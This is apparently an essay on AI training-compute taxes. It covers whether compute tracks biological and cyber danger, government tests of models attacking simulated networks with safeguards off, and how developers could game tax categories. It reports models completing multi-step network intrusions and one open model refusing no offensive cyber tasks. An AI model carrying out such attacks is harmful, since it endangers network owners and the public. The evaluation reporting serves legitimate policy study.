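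If b were large and the other two terms small, a single tax rate per FLOP would be a reasonable proxy for danger within biology. A large c would favour a fixed charge for using sensitive data, however small the model. A large d, which the experiment points to, would favour a higher rate on compute used to train on such data. The rate per FLOP should probably fall as models grow, since 375 times more compute produced only a moderate improvement in that experiment. If all three terms were small, neither compute nor data type would identify the dangerous models, and a government would have to test models one by one.

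## Can small general and cyber models do serious harm?

The evidence is better on cyberattacks than on biology because government institutes run the same tests on successive language models. Small models can already do much of the work in a fraud or disinformation campaign. But in the hardest public test so far, only the newest frontier models broke into a well-secured network unaided.

### Fraud and catastrophe

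Fraud is common, but each victim loses a limited sum, and banks and police can learn from one wave of scams before the next. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) cites an FBI figure of $2.9 billion for 2023 losses to business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment. A catastrophic cyberattack would do far more damage at once, for example by shutting down power, hospitals and payments across a country for weeks.

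Fraud and a rare, catastrophic attack can have similar expected costs. A 1 in 350 chance each year of a $1 trillion attack also comes to about $2.9 billion a year. But a government can count last year's fraud losses, correct its policy and pursue the people responsible, while it can't learn by trial and error from an attack that may happen only once. The case for taxing training in advance is therefore much weaker for fraud, even if small models cause a great deal of it.

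### Crime on consumer hardware

Puri, a researcher at RAND, downloaded test results for more than 5,000 open language models from a public leaderboard on Hugging Face. Each model's score is its average on six tests of reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and following instructions. For each date, Puri took the models that had beaten a given score and recorded the 25th percentile of their sizes. For a score of 35%, that size fell about tenfold in a year.

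These tests are old. The highest score on the leaderboard was 52%, and the study's main examples, Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, are several generations behind. Puri also accepts that developers may have tuned their models to the tests, which would make small models look better than they are.

The tax can also fall much less than model size does, because developers often train small models on much more data. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens takes 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, and training a 7-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion takes 6.3 × 10^23. At the illustrative rate of $1 per 10^18 FLOP, the tax falls by only a quarter, from $840,000 to $630,000.

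Puri then estimated the compute that criminals would need to run four kinds of campaign with models of up to 30 billion parameters: fraudulent emails, voice cloning, faked images for extortion, and political disinformation. Puri based the scale of the campaigns on real cases. The disinformation campaign, for example, copied a network of 13,000 automated accounts that posted about 65,000 tweets around the Brexit referendum. Puri measured the compute needed to produce each image, sentence or audio clip on an older data-centre chip, varied the assumptions at random, and multiplied the upper estimates by ten to allow for tasks the simulation left out.

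One such chip or a high-end Apple desktop computer would be enough for most of the estimates. Ten of the older chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be enough for even the highest. However, the simulation assumes that small models are good enough for the campaigns to succeed, which Puri says nobody has fully proved. The email case also assumes that the criminals already control company accounts.

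Puri reports that five ordinary workloads all need more compute than any of the campaigns, which looks right for the heaviest workloads but wrong for the lightest. Predicting the structures of 559 proteins with AlphaFold takes 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP, and training an ad recommendation system takes 10^18 to 10^19. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a 7-billion-parameter model could write 65,000 posts of 75 tokens each with about 7 × 10^16. But Puri puts a day of transcribing calls at a 20-person call centre at only 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP. Even so, a compute limit low enough to stop the disinformation campaign would also stop a good deal of biology research.

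All of these figures are for running models, so a fraudster who downloads a finished model would owe no training tax.

### Attacks on whole networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests whether models can carry out a complete attack on a cyber range, a simulated computer network. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

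AISI then spent five months on a harder range called Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models. The times and costs below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Complete attacks on Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
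|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI switched off the models' safeguards, nobody defended the network during the attacks, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Still, all three models faced the same range, and the older one never completed it. This is the strongest evidence that the most serious cyber ability appears first at the frontier, where a compute tax is heaviest.

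Other tests show a less abrupt change between the same two generations, with the earlier model already succeeding at some attacks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, reports that the success rate on attacks against real software and hardware rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult class.

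A moderate difference in skill can decide whether a long attack succeeds. If a model completes each step 90% of the time and can't retry, its chance of completing 32 steps in a row is about 3%. At 99% per step, the chance is about 73%. A small model could therefore do well on single tasks but almost never finish a long attack, and a fairly modest improvement could suddenly make it dangerous.

The network tests also compare new models with old ones, which isn't quite the same as comparing more compute with less. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published how much compute they used to train these models. Mythos Preview improved without a new release. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as many as the earlier version, and completed a range that no model had finished before. If the extra training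 was a small part of the total, its developer would have paid very little compute tax for that improvement.

Sceptics doubt that even the abilities of frontier models have created much danger so far. Epoch AI's *Compiling all the public evidence on Mythos Preview’s cyber abilities* recounts their argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet no catastrophe followed its launch. This is somewhat reassuring, but a few months without a catastrophe are weak evidence about rare events. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1% a month, three months would pass without one 97% of the time.

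### Open-weight and narrow cyber models

Large open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese models with earlier closed models. On 70 short cyber tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best models released four months before it. On The Last Ones, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, and matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 before stalling. A full-length run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either Claude model.

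CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's AI testing office, also rates the model's cyber ability on par with that of Opus 4.6. Other open models have done worse. In a joint British and American test in July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while leading US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

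Open models can do real damage without completing a network attack. Lee reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six versions of a widely used program for about $1,000 each. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that its predecessor, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks that a safety nonprofit set it.

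These models are far too large for a single consumer chip, so their results are only indirect evidence about small ones. There is even less evidence on narrow cyber models. Some companies publish them (Cisco has an open-weight one called Antares), but few public results compare a narrow model's size, training cost and score with those of a frontier model. The hypothetical 8-billion-parameter cyber model from the first section, which would be taxed $4,800, is a plausible product, but the published tests don't show how far it would get on The Last Ones.

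How much of the danger a frontier tax would cover depends largely on why weaker models stall. AISI says it can't tell from its results whether a model lacks the cyber skill for a particular step or the ability to plan and keep going over a long task. If models lack cyber skill, a developer might supply it with little compute by training a small model on specialised material. If they lack long-term planning, the developer would probably need a strong general model, and the tax would cover much of the danger.

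### How ability reaches small models

Better algorithms are one way to get the same ability from less training compute. Kembery cites an estimate that the training compute a language model needs for a given ability halves every 8.4 months, close to the nine-month figure mentioned earlier. A year of progress would then cut the compute needed by a factor of 2.7, or 4.8 at the fast end of the uncertainty range.

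Algorithmic progress, at a factor of 2.7 a year, is much too slow to bring a frontier model's abilities to a small model within a year. Suppose that a frontier model takes 10^27 FLOP to train, and that a 30-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens matches it a year later. The small model uses 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about 370 times less. Better algorithms explain a factor of 2.7 of that, which leaves a factor of nearly 140 unexplained. Part of the explanation may be that small models match frontier models on tests but not in real work.

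Distillation probably explains much of the rest. A small model trains on worked answers from a strong model, so it learns the skill from clean examples instead of from an enormous amount of ordinary text. In 2024, Kembery gave the example of Microsoft's Phi series, whose training data included textbook-style questions written by GPT-3.5. The Phi models matched or beat models about twice their size on some tests.

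A training-compute tax counts only the compute used to update a model's own parameters. If the 8-billion-parameter cyber model learned from 100 billion tokens of a teacher model's output, its developer would still owe $4,800, although training the teacher cost $1 billion in tax. The tax also leaves out the compute used to run the teacher. If the teacher uses 500 billion parameters on each token, generating those tokens would take about 10^23 FLOP (2 × 500 billion × 100 billion), or 20 times as much as training the cyber model.

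Including the compute used to write the training data, as EU law does for its thresholds, would raise the student's bill to about $105,000. This would better reflect what went into the student, but the bill would still be about a ten-thousandth of the teacher's. Including the teacher's training too would tax the same run again for every student, the same problem as with fine-tuned models. A government could instead charge the teacher's developer for the expected harm from the teacher's students, much like a release charge, but the developer may not know who is copying the model's outputs.

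Small models can also make up for some missing ability by running longer. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks in AISI's set every time. It solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. But longer runs don't seem to fully substitute for a stronger model. AISI found that recent models gain the most from extra tokens, while GLM-5.2 stalled on The Last Ones with a limit of 100 million tokens.

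### A lag of about a year

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones depend on the task and on the size of the open model. In general ability, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed by four months on average in the first part of 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the lag in early December at 93 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo. The lag appears longer for cyberattacks. AISI's July estimate was 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the lag at 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3.

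Models that run on one consumer chip are further behind the frontier. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best of them matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. That estimate is more than a year old and comes from general tests, so 12 months is a reasonable guess for their lag in cyber ability, but it may be too short.

AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, a model 12 months behind the frontier can reliably complete tasks about a sixth as long. If frontier models can handle tasks that take an expert twelve hours, the older model can handle tasks that take two. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded this trend, so the gap may have grown.

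Suppose that, without a compute tax, frontier models would gain a dangerous cyber ability in month 0 and models on one consumer chip would gain it in month 12. Suppose also that the tax delays the frontier by six months. The effect on small models depends on how much of that delay carries over to them.

| Share of the delay passed on | Frontier models gain the ability | Small models gain it | Defenders' head start |
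|---|---|---|---|
| All | Month 6 | Month 18 | 12 months |
| Half | Month 6 | Month 15 | 9 months |
| None | Month 6 | Month 12 | 6 months |

The head start is the time during which defenders can use the stronger models to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can run the same ability at home:

head start = original lag − delay × (1 − share passed on)

If small models progress independently of the frontier, the tax doesn't postpone the danger from them, and it halves the time defenders have to prepare with better models. A delay of more than 12 months would let the barely taxed small models reach dangerous capabilities before frontier models do. If small models depend on distillation, nearly all of the delay should carry over to them, because a small model can't be distilled from a frontier model that doesn't exist yet. Kembery describes a similar "slipstream effect", in which progress at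 the frontier reduces the compute that smaller models need. So although distillation weakens the tax on each small model, it strengthens the case that a frontier tax delays all of them.

The delay is valuable mainly if defenders use it. Suppose small models with this ability cause $200 million of expected harm a month. If the full six-month delay carries over to these models, the tax prevents $1.2 billion of expected harm. But from month 18, expected harm is still $200 million a month unless companies and hospitals have used the delay to replace old software and fix known weaknesses.

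### Testing whether cyber danger follows compute

AISI already has a set of tasks, several cyber ranges and results for many models. It lacks training compute figures for the closed models, but the companies could share these in confidence. AISI could then measure how much success rises with compute, how well compute predicts success among models released at about the same time, and whether the relationship weakens each year.

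Small models would need a separate experiment. Researchers could take several sizes of one open model family, all trained on the same data, and record how many steps of The Last Ones each completes. They could then train some of the smaller models further, on cyber material or on a stronger model's answers, and test them again. Running each model with several token limits would show whether a higher limit gets a small model past the point where it stalls.

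Suppose the results show that each tenfold increase in compute adds five steps, and that specialised training on 100 billion tokens adds ten steps to an 8-billion-parameter model originally trained on 15 trillion. The specialised training would then add as many steps as a hundredfold increase in compute. The developer would owe $4,800 in tax for the specialised training, while the hundredfold increase would add about $71 million. In that case, compute would be a poor proxy for the danger of narrow cyber models. If specialised training added only one step, the gap for these models would matter much less.

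The ranges should also include people or software that respond to an attack, since real companies often have them. AISI plans to add such defences. A model that completes every undefended range may still fail once a defender notices it, and small models might fail sooner if they make more mistakes.

Tests of what models can do don't measure how much harm they cause, so investigators would also need to record which models attackers use. Puri notes that reports on attacks rarely disclose this. If criminals with access to strong open models keep choosing small ones, model quality is probably not what limits them, and taxing either frontier training or small models would do little to stop them.

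## Can tax categories be drawn that developers cannot game?

If training data or specialised training matters more than compute, a government will want to tax some kinds of model more than others. Developers will have a reason to move their models into a lower-taxed category. Taxes on tobacco, food and drink show how companies respond to that incentive.

### Pipe tobacco and heavier cigars

Until 2009, the US taxed pipe tobacco and roll-your-own cigarette tobacco at the same federal rate of $1.10 a pound. Congress then raised the rate to $2.83 for pipe tobacco and $24.78 for roll-your-own. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported the effect on sales in *Tobacco Taxes* (2012). Between the 2008 and 2011 fiscal years, annual sales of roll-your-own tobacco fell from 19.7 million pounds to 5.2 million, while sales of pipe tobacco rose from 3.2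 million to 30.5 million. The new buyers were mostly rolling cigarettes with pipe tobacco, and combined sales of the two products grew faster than before the tax increase.

Many manufacturers had only changed the label. GAO approached 15 makers of pipe tobacco, and the three that agreed to talk had all switched from roll-your-own to pipe tobacco. One had changed the cut of its tobacco but acknowledged that this made no real difference. A representative of another knew of no difference between the two products except the tax rate.

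The law made this easy because it defined the two products by their appearance, type, packaging and labelling, and by the use these suggested. In June 2009 the Treasury required the words "pipe tobacco" on the packaging, but the shift continued. The Treasury then asked for ideas for a physical test to tell the products apart. Companies suggested testing moisture, cut and variety of tobacco but disagreed about the standards, and some warned that smokers could grind a coarse cut finer with a kitchen appliance. GAO's *Tobacco Taxes* (2025) reports that the legal definitions still do not specify any physical difference.

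Cigars already had a physical test, under which a cigar is legally small if a thousand weigh 3 pounds or less. After 2009 the tax on small cigars was $50.33 per thousand, while the tax on large ones was 52.75% of the manufacturer's price, up to a cap. For cigars that sold at $50 per thousand, the large-cigar tax was only $26.38. Manufacturers could qualify for it by adding slightly more tobacco to each cigar. Sales of small cigars fell from 5.3 billion to 0.8 billion in three years, and sales of large ones rose from 4.8 billion to 10.3 billion.

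GAO's 2012 report estimated that the two shifts had cost the government between $615 million and $1.1 billion by September 2011, depending on how much smokers would have cut back at higher prices. GAO's *Tobacco Taxes* (2019) put the total at $2.5 billion to $3.9 billion by September 2018. By fiscal year 2024, roll-your-own's share of the combined roll-your-own and pipe tobacco market had fallen to 5%, from 78% in 2008, and large cigars' share of the cigar market had risen from about half to about 98%.

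In the second failure, weight was a poor test because a slightly heavier cigar is no less harmful. Vague wording can't explain the failure, since a tax office can weigh a cigar precisely.

### The Jaffa Cake dispute

British value added tax (VAT) shows a different problem, because it can tax cakes and biscuits differently although neither has a generally accepted definition. HMRC's *VFOOD6260*, a page from the UK tax authority's staff manual, explains that a cake is free of VAT even if covered in chocolate, while a biscuit wholly or partly covered in chocolate is taxed at the standard rate. Jaffa Cakes have a sponge base and a chocolate top, and are sold alongside biscuits. Officials had treated them as cakes since VAT began, though HMRC records that they always had misgivings.

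In a 1991 case, the tax authority argued that Jaffa Cakes were biscuits. According to *United Biscuits (UK) Ltd*, a case summary by the accountancy body ACCA, the manufacturer showed that the sponge had virtually the same ingredients as traditional sponge cake, had the same texture and moistness, and was a substantial part of the product. Jaffa Cakes stayed free of VAT.

The Jaffa Cake case shows that a product with features of two categories can be hard to classify even when nobody designed it to avoid tax. HMRC now accepts that such a product can go in either category if it has enough of that category's characteristics, and that the view of an ordinary person matters. That view is less helpful for classifying AI models, because few ordinary people have an opinion on whether a model trained on both scientific papers and protein sequences is a biological model.

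The same company was in another dispute in the First-tier Tribunal's *United Biscuits (UK) Ltd v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2023), this time over whether its Blissfuls biscuits were "partly covered" in chocolate. They have a layer of chocolate under a biscuit logo that leaves some of the layer exposed. The tax publisher Ross Martin reports that the tribunal agreed with HMRC that the biscuits were partly covered, so the standard rate applied.

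### Why the sugar levy worked better

When the UK's soft drinks levy began in April 2018, companies paid nothing on drinks with less than 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, 18 pence a litre on drinks with at least 5 but less than 8 grams, and 24 pence a litre on drinks with 8 grams or more. Many manufacturers cut the sugar in their drinks, some before the levy took effect.

These companies avoided tax just as the cigar makers did, and the government lost revenue in both cases. But a company that cut a drink from 10 grams of sugar per 100 ml to 4.9 removed 51 grams from every litre. The purpose of the levy was to cut sugar, so the cheap way to avoid the tax also reduced the harm.

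The levy still had some of the faults of a stepped tax. Cutting a drink's sugar from 5.1 grams per 100 millilitres to 4.9 saved 18 pence a litre in tax but removed only 2 grams of sugar per litre, and cutting it from 4.9 to 3 saved nothing more. Such steps can be wasteful even when they encourage the right kind of change. Slemrod (2013), in *Buenas Notches*, describes the US tax on cars with high fuel consumption, which fell in steps as fuel economy improved. Improving by a tenth of a mile per gallon could save as much as $1,700 in tax, and carmakers made many small improvements just large enough to reach the next step. In an earlier study, Sallee and Slemrod calculated that the average reward was $4,720 per mile per gallon, when the ideal reward was $800, so carmakers spent more on the changes than they were worth to society.

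### The theory of drawing lines

*A characteristics approach to optimal taxation* (Gillitzer, Kleven and Slemrod, 2017) explains these cases by treating each product as a bundle of characteristics, such as a car's engine size and style. A government can't set a separate rate for every bundle, so it picks a cutoff on one characteristic and taxes everything beyond it at a higher rate. A tiny change at the cutoff then alters the whole tax bill, which creates a notch like the one at the edge of a size exemption.

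Suppose the higher rate applies to cars with engines above 2 litres. People who wanted a smaller engine are unaffected. Many who wanted one slightly above 2 litres settle for exactly 2, and people who wanted a much larger one pay the higher rate. Sales therefore cluster at 2 litres, with few just above it.

Companies may also invent products that nobody would have wanted without the tax. When Indonesia taxed motorcycles less than cars, manufacturers built three-wheeled motorcycles with benches for up to eight passengers. Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, and panel trucks with glass windows and upholstered back seats soon appeared there. American companies avoided a tax on arrow shafts of 18 inches or more by making shafts 17.9 inches long.

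Two simple formulas capture the difference between cigars and soft drinks. A company will change its product to avoid the tax if:

tax saved > cost of the change + value lost to customers

But the tax saved is only a transfer from the government to the company, so the effect on society is:

net benefit = harm removed − cost of the change − value lost to customers

Making a cigar heavier at best removes no harm, so every such change is a waste, but cutting much of the sugar from a drink may remove a lot of harm.

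Gillitzer and colleagues prove that a government free to set any tax on any product would never use a notch, because it could raise the rate gradually. With only two rates available, some notch is usually worth having. They derive the best place for the line between the two rates by weighing the revenue lost when more people move to the low-tax side against the distortion in what people buy. Other things being equal, the line should go where few people will be tempted to cross it.

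Slemrod cites a result that the more alike two products are, the smaller the difference between their tax rates should be. Roll-your-own and pipe tobacco are nearly identical, which suggests taxing them at almost the same rate, and GAO has asked Congress since 2012 to consider equal rates. In 2025 it estimated that raising the pipe tobacco rate to match the roll-your-own rate would bring in an extra $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion over five years.

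This result comes from models of taxes meant to raise revenue, whereas the case for taxing biological models at a higher rate is that they may do more harm. But Gillitzer and colleagues expect the same bunching just below the line when a government taxes harmful products using a proxy for the harm.

### Four possible markers for AI models

Faivre and Cen expect similar behaviour from AI companies, which could relabel a system or slightly change its design to escape a definition while keeping most of its functions. How easily they could do this depends on which marker puts a model in the high-tax category.

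| Marker | Who can check it | Cost of avoiding it | Does avoidance lower the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of biological data | An auditor with the training data and logs | Some extra compute, or none | No |
| Declared purpose | Anyone can read it, but only the developer knows if it is true | Almost nothing, apart from lost sales | No |
| Architecture | Anyone with the model's code and weights | A redesign, or a switch to an existing alternative | Probably not |
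| Presence of listed data | An auditor with the training data and logs | Lost ability if the developer omits the data, and little if it hides the data | Only if the developer really omits the data |

### Share of biological data

The 2023 US executive order applied its lower threshold, 10^23 operations, to models trained on "primarily biological sequence data", which most naturally means more than half. Epoch AI cites Galactica-120B, a language model trained with more than 10^23 operations on data that included large protein and gene databases. It probably escaped the lower threshold because most of its data was not biological sequences.

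Galactica's developers released it before the order existed, so they weren't trying to avoid it. Under a tax, other developers could copy the pattern deliberately. A protein model with 100 billion parameters, trained only on 1 trillion tokens of protein data, would use 6 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute, the same as xTrimoPGLM-100B. If the rate per 10^18 FLOP were $1,000 for primarily biological models and $1 for all others, the thousandfold ratio considered earlier, the developer would owe $600 million.

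Now the developer adds slightly more than 1 trillion tokens of ordinary text. The biological share falls just below 50%, but the model still learns from every protein sequence. Training compute doubles to 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which costs about $830,000 more at the chip prices used earlier, while the tax falls by almost $599 million, to $1.2 million.

A developer that starts with a mixed dataset needs even less padding:

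extra tokens needed = (2 × biological share − 1) × original tokens

If 60% of the data is biological, adding 20% more tokens is enough to reach the line.

The way the tax office measures the share can make avoidance cheaper still:

- If it counts the distinct tokens in the dataset and not how often the model trains on them, a developer could go through 100 billion protein tokens ten times and a slightly larger body of text once. Less than half of the dataset would be biological, but about 91% of the training would be. The padding would cost about $83,000.
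- If it counts a parent model's data, a developer could download a language model of the same size, already trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, and train it on the 1 trillion protein tokens. The biological share would be about 6%, with no padding at all.

Lowering the line makes padding more expensive. To bring the biological share below 1%, the developer would need 99 trillion tokens of text. The extra compute would cost about $82 million and the tax would be $60 million, which together is still far less than $600 million. Padding would remain worthwhile until the line fell to about 0.24%, assuming that so much text didn't degrade the model. A line that low would also catch general models trained on a fair amount of biology. A frontier developer just above it would owe $1 trillion on a run of 10^27 FLOP.

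A judge could try to disregard data that a developer added only to save tax. But text can serve a real purpose in a biological model by letting scientists ask questions in plain English, and a tax office would find it hard to prove that the developer didn't want that feature. In the tobacco case, Treasury officials said they had no authority to recover revenue lost through legitimate changes to cigars.

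The simplest fix is to charge the higher rate only on the compute used for biological data, which removes the notch. The developer of the protein model would then owe $600 million for the protein data, no matter how much text it added, and about $600,000 more if it added 1 trillion tokens of text. Adding text would no longer lower the tax, but the tax office would still have to decide what counts as biological data and check how much of it the developer used.

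### Declared purpose

Developers could avoid a higher tax rate on models they describe as biological by changing the description, much as manufacturers avoided the tax on roll-your-own tobacco by relabeling it. A developer could replace "protein design model" with "general sequence model" on its web page and tax return, at no cost and without changing the model.

Even an honest description of a model may be a poor guide to its later uses. Epoch AI notes that researchers adapted the protein structure predictor AlphaFold 2 to predict which mutations cause disease and how several proteins fit together.

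Faivre and Cen suggest classifying companies by how they market their products, which would make relabelling more expensive. A company that earns an extra $10 million by selling its model as a drug-design tool would lose that income if it dropped the label, so it would keep the label if the extra tax were less than $10 million. This gives a tax office some influence over commercial developers, but none over a university lab that gives its model away.

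Peppin and colleagues advise researchers to concentrate on models built for biology, which is reasonable when deciding what to study. If a tax used the same category, developers would have a reason to stop disclosing what their models are for, which would make the researchers' work harder.

The government could set tax categories by testing what models can do rather than by their intended use. Faivre and Cen consider lower taxes for models that do well on safety tests, but warn that companies may learn to pass the tests without much reducing the underlying risk. Likewise, if a high score on a biology test raised the tax, a developer could train its model to score badly.

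### Architecture

A model's architecture is the arrangement of calculations inside it. Anyone with the code and weights can see the architecture, so the developer of an open-weight model can't easily lie about it.

Architecture doesn't separate biological models from others, because many biological models use the transformer, the same design as OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. Epoch AI lists xTrimoPGLM-100B and the DNA model Nucleotide Transformer among the biological models that do. A higher tax rate for transformers would therefore also apply to almost every language model.

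A narrower rule could list the designs built specifically for proteins, such as RoseTTAFold's. But developers already have alternatives, as Epoch AI notes that many of the best structure predictors, including ESMFold, are adapted protein language models. Suppose a lab could match RoseTTAFold with an unlisted design that took ten times as much compute. At the thousandfold ratio, its tax would fall from $370,000 to $3,700, while the extra compute would cost about $4,600. The lab would have a less efficient model that did the same things, much like the panel trucks with upholstered seats.

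### Listed data

A charge for training on listed data, such as the upper Biosecurity Data Levels, is the closest of the four to the sugar levy. A developer can avoid the charge by leaving the data out, which makes the model somewhat less capable and the public somewhat safer.

The experiment by Maiwald and colleagues suggests that the size of that gain depends on which data the developer omits, and that the gain may last only until somebody fine-tunes a published model on the missing data.

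The larger weakness is that a developer could keep the data and hide it. A laboratory test can measure the sugar in a soft drink, but nobody can reliably tell from a finished model exactly what data went into it. An auditor would need the real training files and logs, and a dishonest developer could provide edited copies. A developer could also replace listed records with very similar unlisted ones, or train on the outputs of another model that had learned from the listed data. None of these methods would make the model much less risky.

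Even with the right files, the auditor may be looking for very little. Only about 2% of the entries in UniProtKB, a large public protein database, come from viruses, and most of those would not be on any list of dangerous data. A computer can compare every record with the list, but a person may have to judge the doubtful ones. If an auditor checks records at random, the chance of finding at least one listed record is:

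chance of detection = 1 − (1 − listed share)^(records checked)

If one record in 1,000 is listed, an auditor who checks 3,000 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one listed record. If one in 100,000 is listed, the auditor has to check 300,000 for the same chance.

A penalty can make up for imperfect detection. Suppose the charge for using listed data is $1 million. A developer that hides the data and is caught pays the charge plus a penalty. Hiding stops being worthwhile when:

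penalty > charge × (1 − chance of detection) ÷ chance of detection

With an 80% chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed $250,000. With a 20% chance, it has to exceed $4 million, which many small labs couldn't pay.

### A trial audit

A government could test these markers by paying teams of engineers to game them. It would start with plans for 30 protein models and use a family of harmless proteins in place of the listed data, so that nobody had to train a dangerous model. For each of the four markers, the teams would try to get every model into the low-tax category while keeping as much of its ability as possible.

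Two auditors would then classify each model separately, without knowing which ones the teams had altered. They would start with only the public description, then also get the code and weights, and finally the training data and logs. If they often disagreed about unaltered models, the category's boundary would be unclear, like the one between cakes and biscuits.

The trial should record how many models escaped, what the changes cost and how much of the ability survived. The last of these needs two comparison models for each plan, one trained with the listed proteins and one without:

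share of ability kept = (altered model's score − score without the data) ÷ (score with the data − score without it)

Suppose a model scores 0.50 on a test involving the listed proteins if it trained on them and 0.38 if it did not. If a developer alters the model to avoid the tax and it still scores 0.49, it has kept about 92% of the ability the tax was meant to discourage, and the marker has failed as cigar weight did. At a score of 0.39, the model has kept about 8%, and the marker has worked as the sugar levy did.

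The models would have to be fairly large, because the smallest models in the experiment by Maiwald and colleagues gained nothing from viral data. Training a model with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens would cost about $2,500. The trial needs 120 altered models and 60 for comparison, so the compute would cost about $450,000, not counting any padding. Salaries would probably cost more than the compute.

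A marker should pass only if escaping it usually costs more than the tax saved or removes most of the ability. Even if none of 30 attempts succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as about 10%, and companies would have more time and money than the teams. In the tobacco case, shops began installing machines that turned loose pipe tobacco into a carton of cigarettes in less than ten minutes, and the number of machines was still growing when GAO reported three years after the tax increase. The government would therefore need to repeat the trial every year or two and let the teams use any methods developers had invented since the last one.

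## When do differentiated rates become regulation by category?

If the government found a marker for dangerous biological models that developers couldn't game, it could tax those models as a separate class at a higher rate. To do so, it would have to define the class, check which models belong to it and judge how dangerous they are. These tasks are most of the work of running a licensing system, in which developers need official permission to train or share a model. If the tax takes as much work as licensing and has the same effect, the government might as well regulate the models directly.

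### Telling a price from a rule

How close a class rate is to a rule depends on whether anyone in the class still chooses to pay it and whether the tax needs information that a rule would not.

A developer will pay the tax if the model is worth more to it than the tax and its other costs combined. Once the rate exceeds every developer's gain, nobody pays and the tax works as a ban. A corrective tax also needs an estimate of the harm in dollars. If officials can set the rate without that estimate, the rate isn't really a price for the harm.

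The class rate is a price if the answer to both questions is yes, and in effect a rule if both answers are no. A government can also estimate the harm carefully and arrive at a rate that nobody pays, in which case a rougher estimate would have worked just as well.

The table compares what officials need to know under each approach.

| Information | Flat tax per FLOP | Class rate per FLOP | Licence | Ban on the class |
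|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Which models are in the class | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expected harm in dollars | Average for all models | Average for the class | No | No |
| Whether the benefit justifies the risk | No | No | Yes, for each applicant | Yes, for the class as a whole |
| How well each developer protects its model | No | No | Yes | No |

Faivre and Cen argue that a tax can change behaviour without settling disputes over how to define AI or prescribing technical requirements. That is largely true of a flat tax on compute, but a separate rate for a class of models requires a definition of that class, just as a licence would. A class rate does spare officials from judging a model's benefits, because each developer decides for itself whether its model is worth the tax, but this advantage is small if the rate is too high for anyone to pay.

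### Yellow margarine

In 1886 Congress put a tax of 2 cents a pound on margarine. In 1902 it raised the rate to 10 cents for margarine artificially coloured to look like butter and cut it to a quarter of a cent for all other margarine. Yellow margarine was therefore usually taxed at 40 times the rate of white.

McCray, a licensed dealer in Ohio, bought a 50-pound package of yellow margarine stamped at the lower tax rate, which applied to margarine without artificial colouring. The stamps came to 12.5 cents, when the higher rate would have been $5, and the government sued for a $50 penalty. The colour came from butter in the recipe, which had been legally dyed yellow. In *McCray v. United States* (1904), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the margarine still counted as artificially coloured. It also upheld the tax, ruling that judges could not strike it down for being too high or for destroying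 a business.

The two sides disagreed about whether people would still buy yellow margarine once it was taxed. McCray argued that people bought margarine as a substitute for butter, that they wouldn't buy it white, and that yellow margarine couldn't compete with butter after a 10-cent tax. The government replied that taxed yellow margarine cost about as much as butter, so people who liked it could still buy it. Production had fallen, but the government said this was because dealers could no longer pass off so much margarine as butter.

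According to the government's figures, the tax was steep but did not amount to a ban. However, if most people bought margarine only because it was cheaper than butter, a tax that removed the price difference would end most sales without forbidding them. Whether a tax works as a ban therefore depends on both the rate and the alternatives available to buyers.

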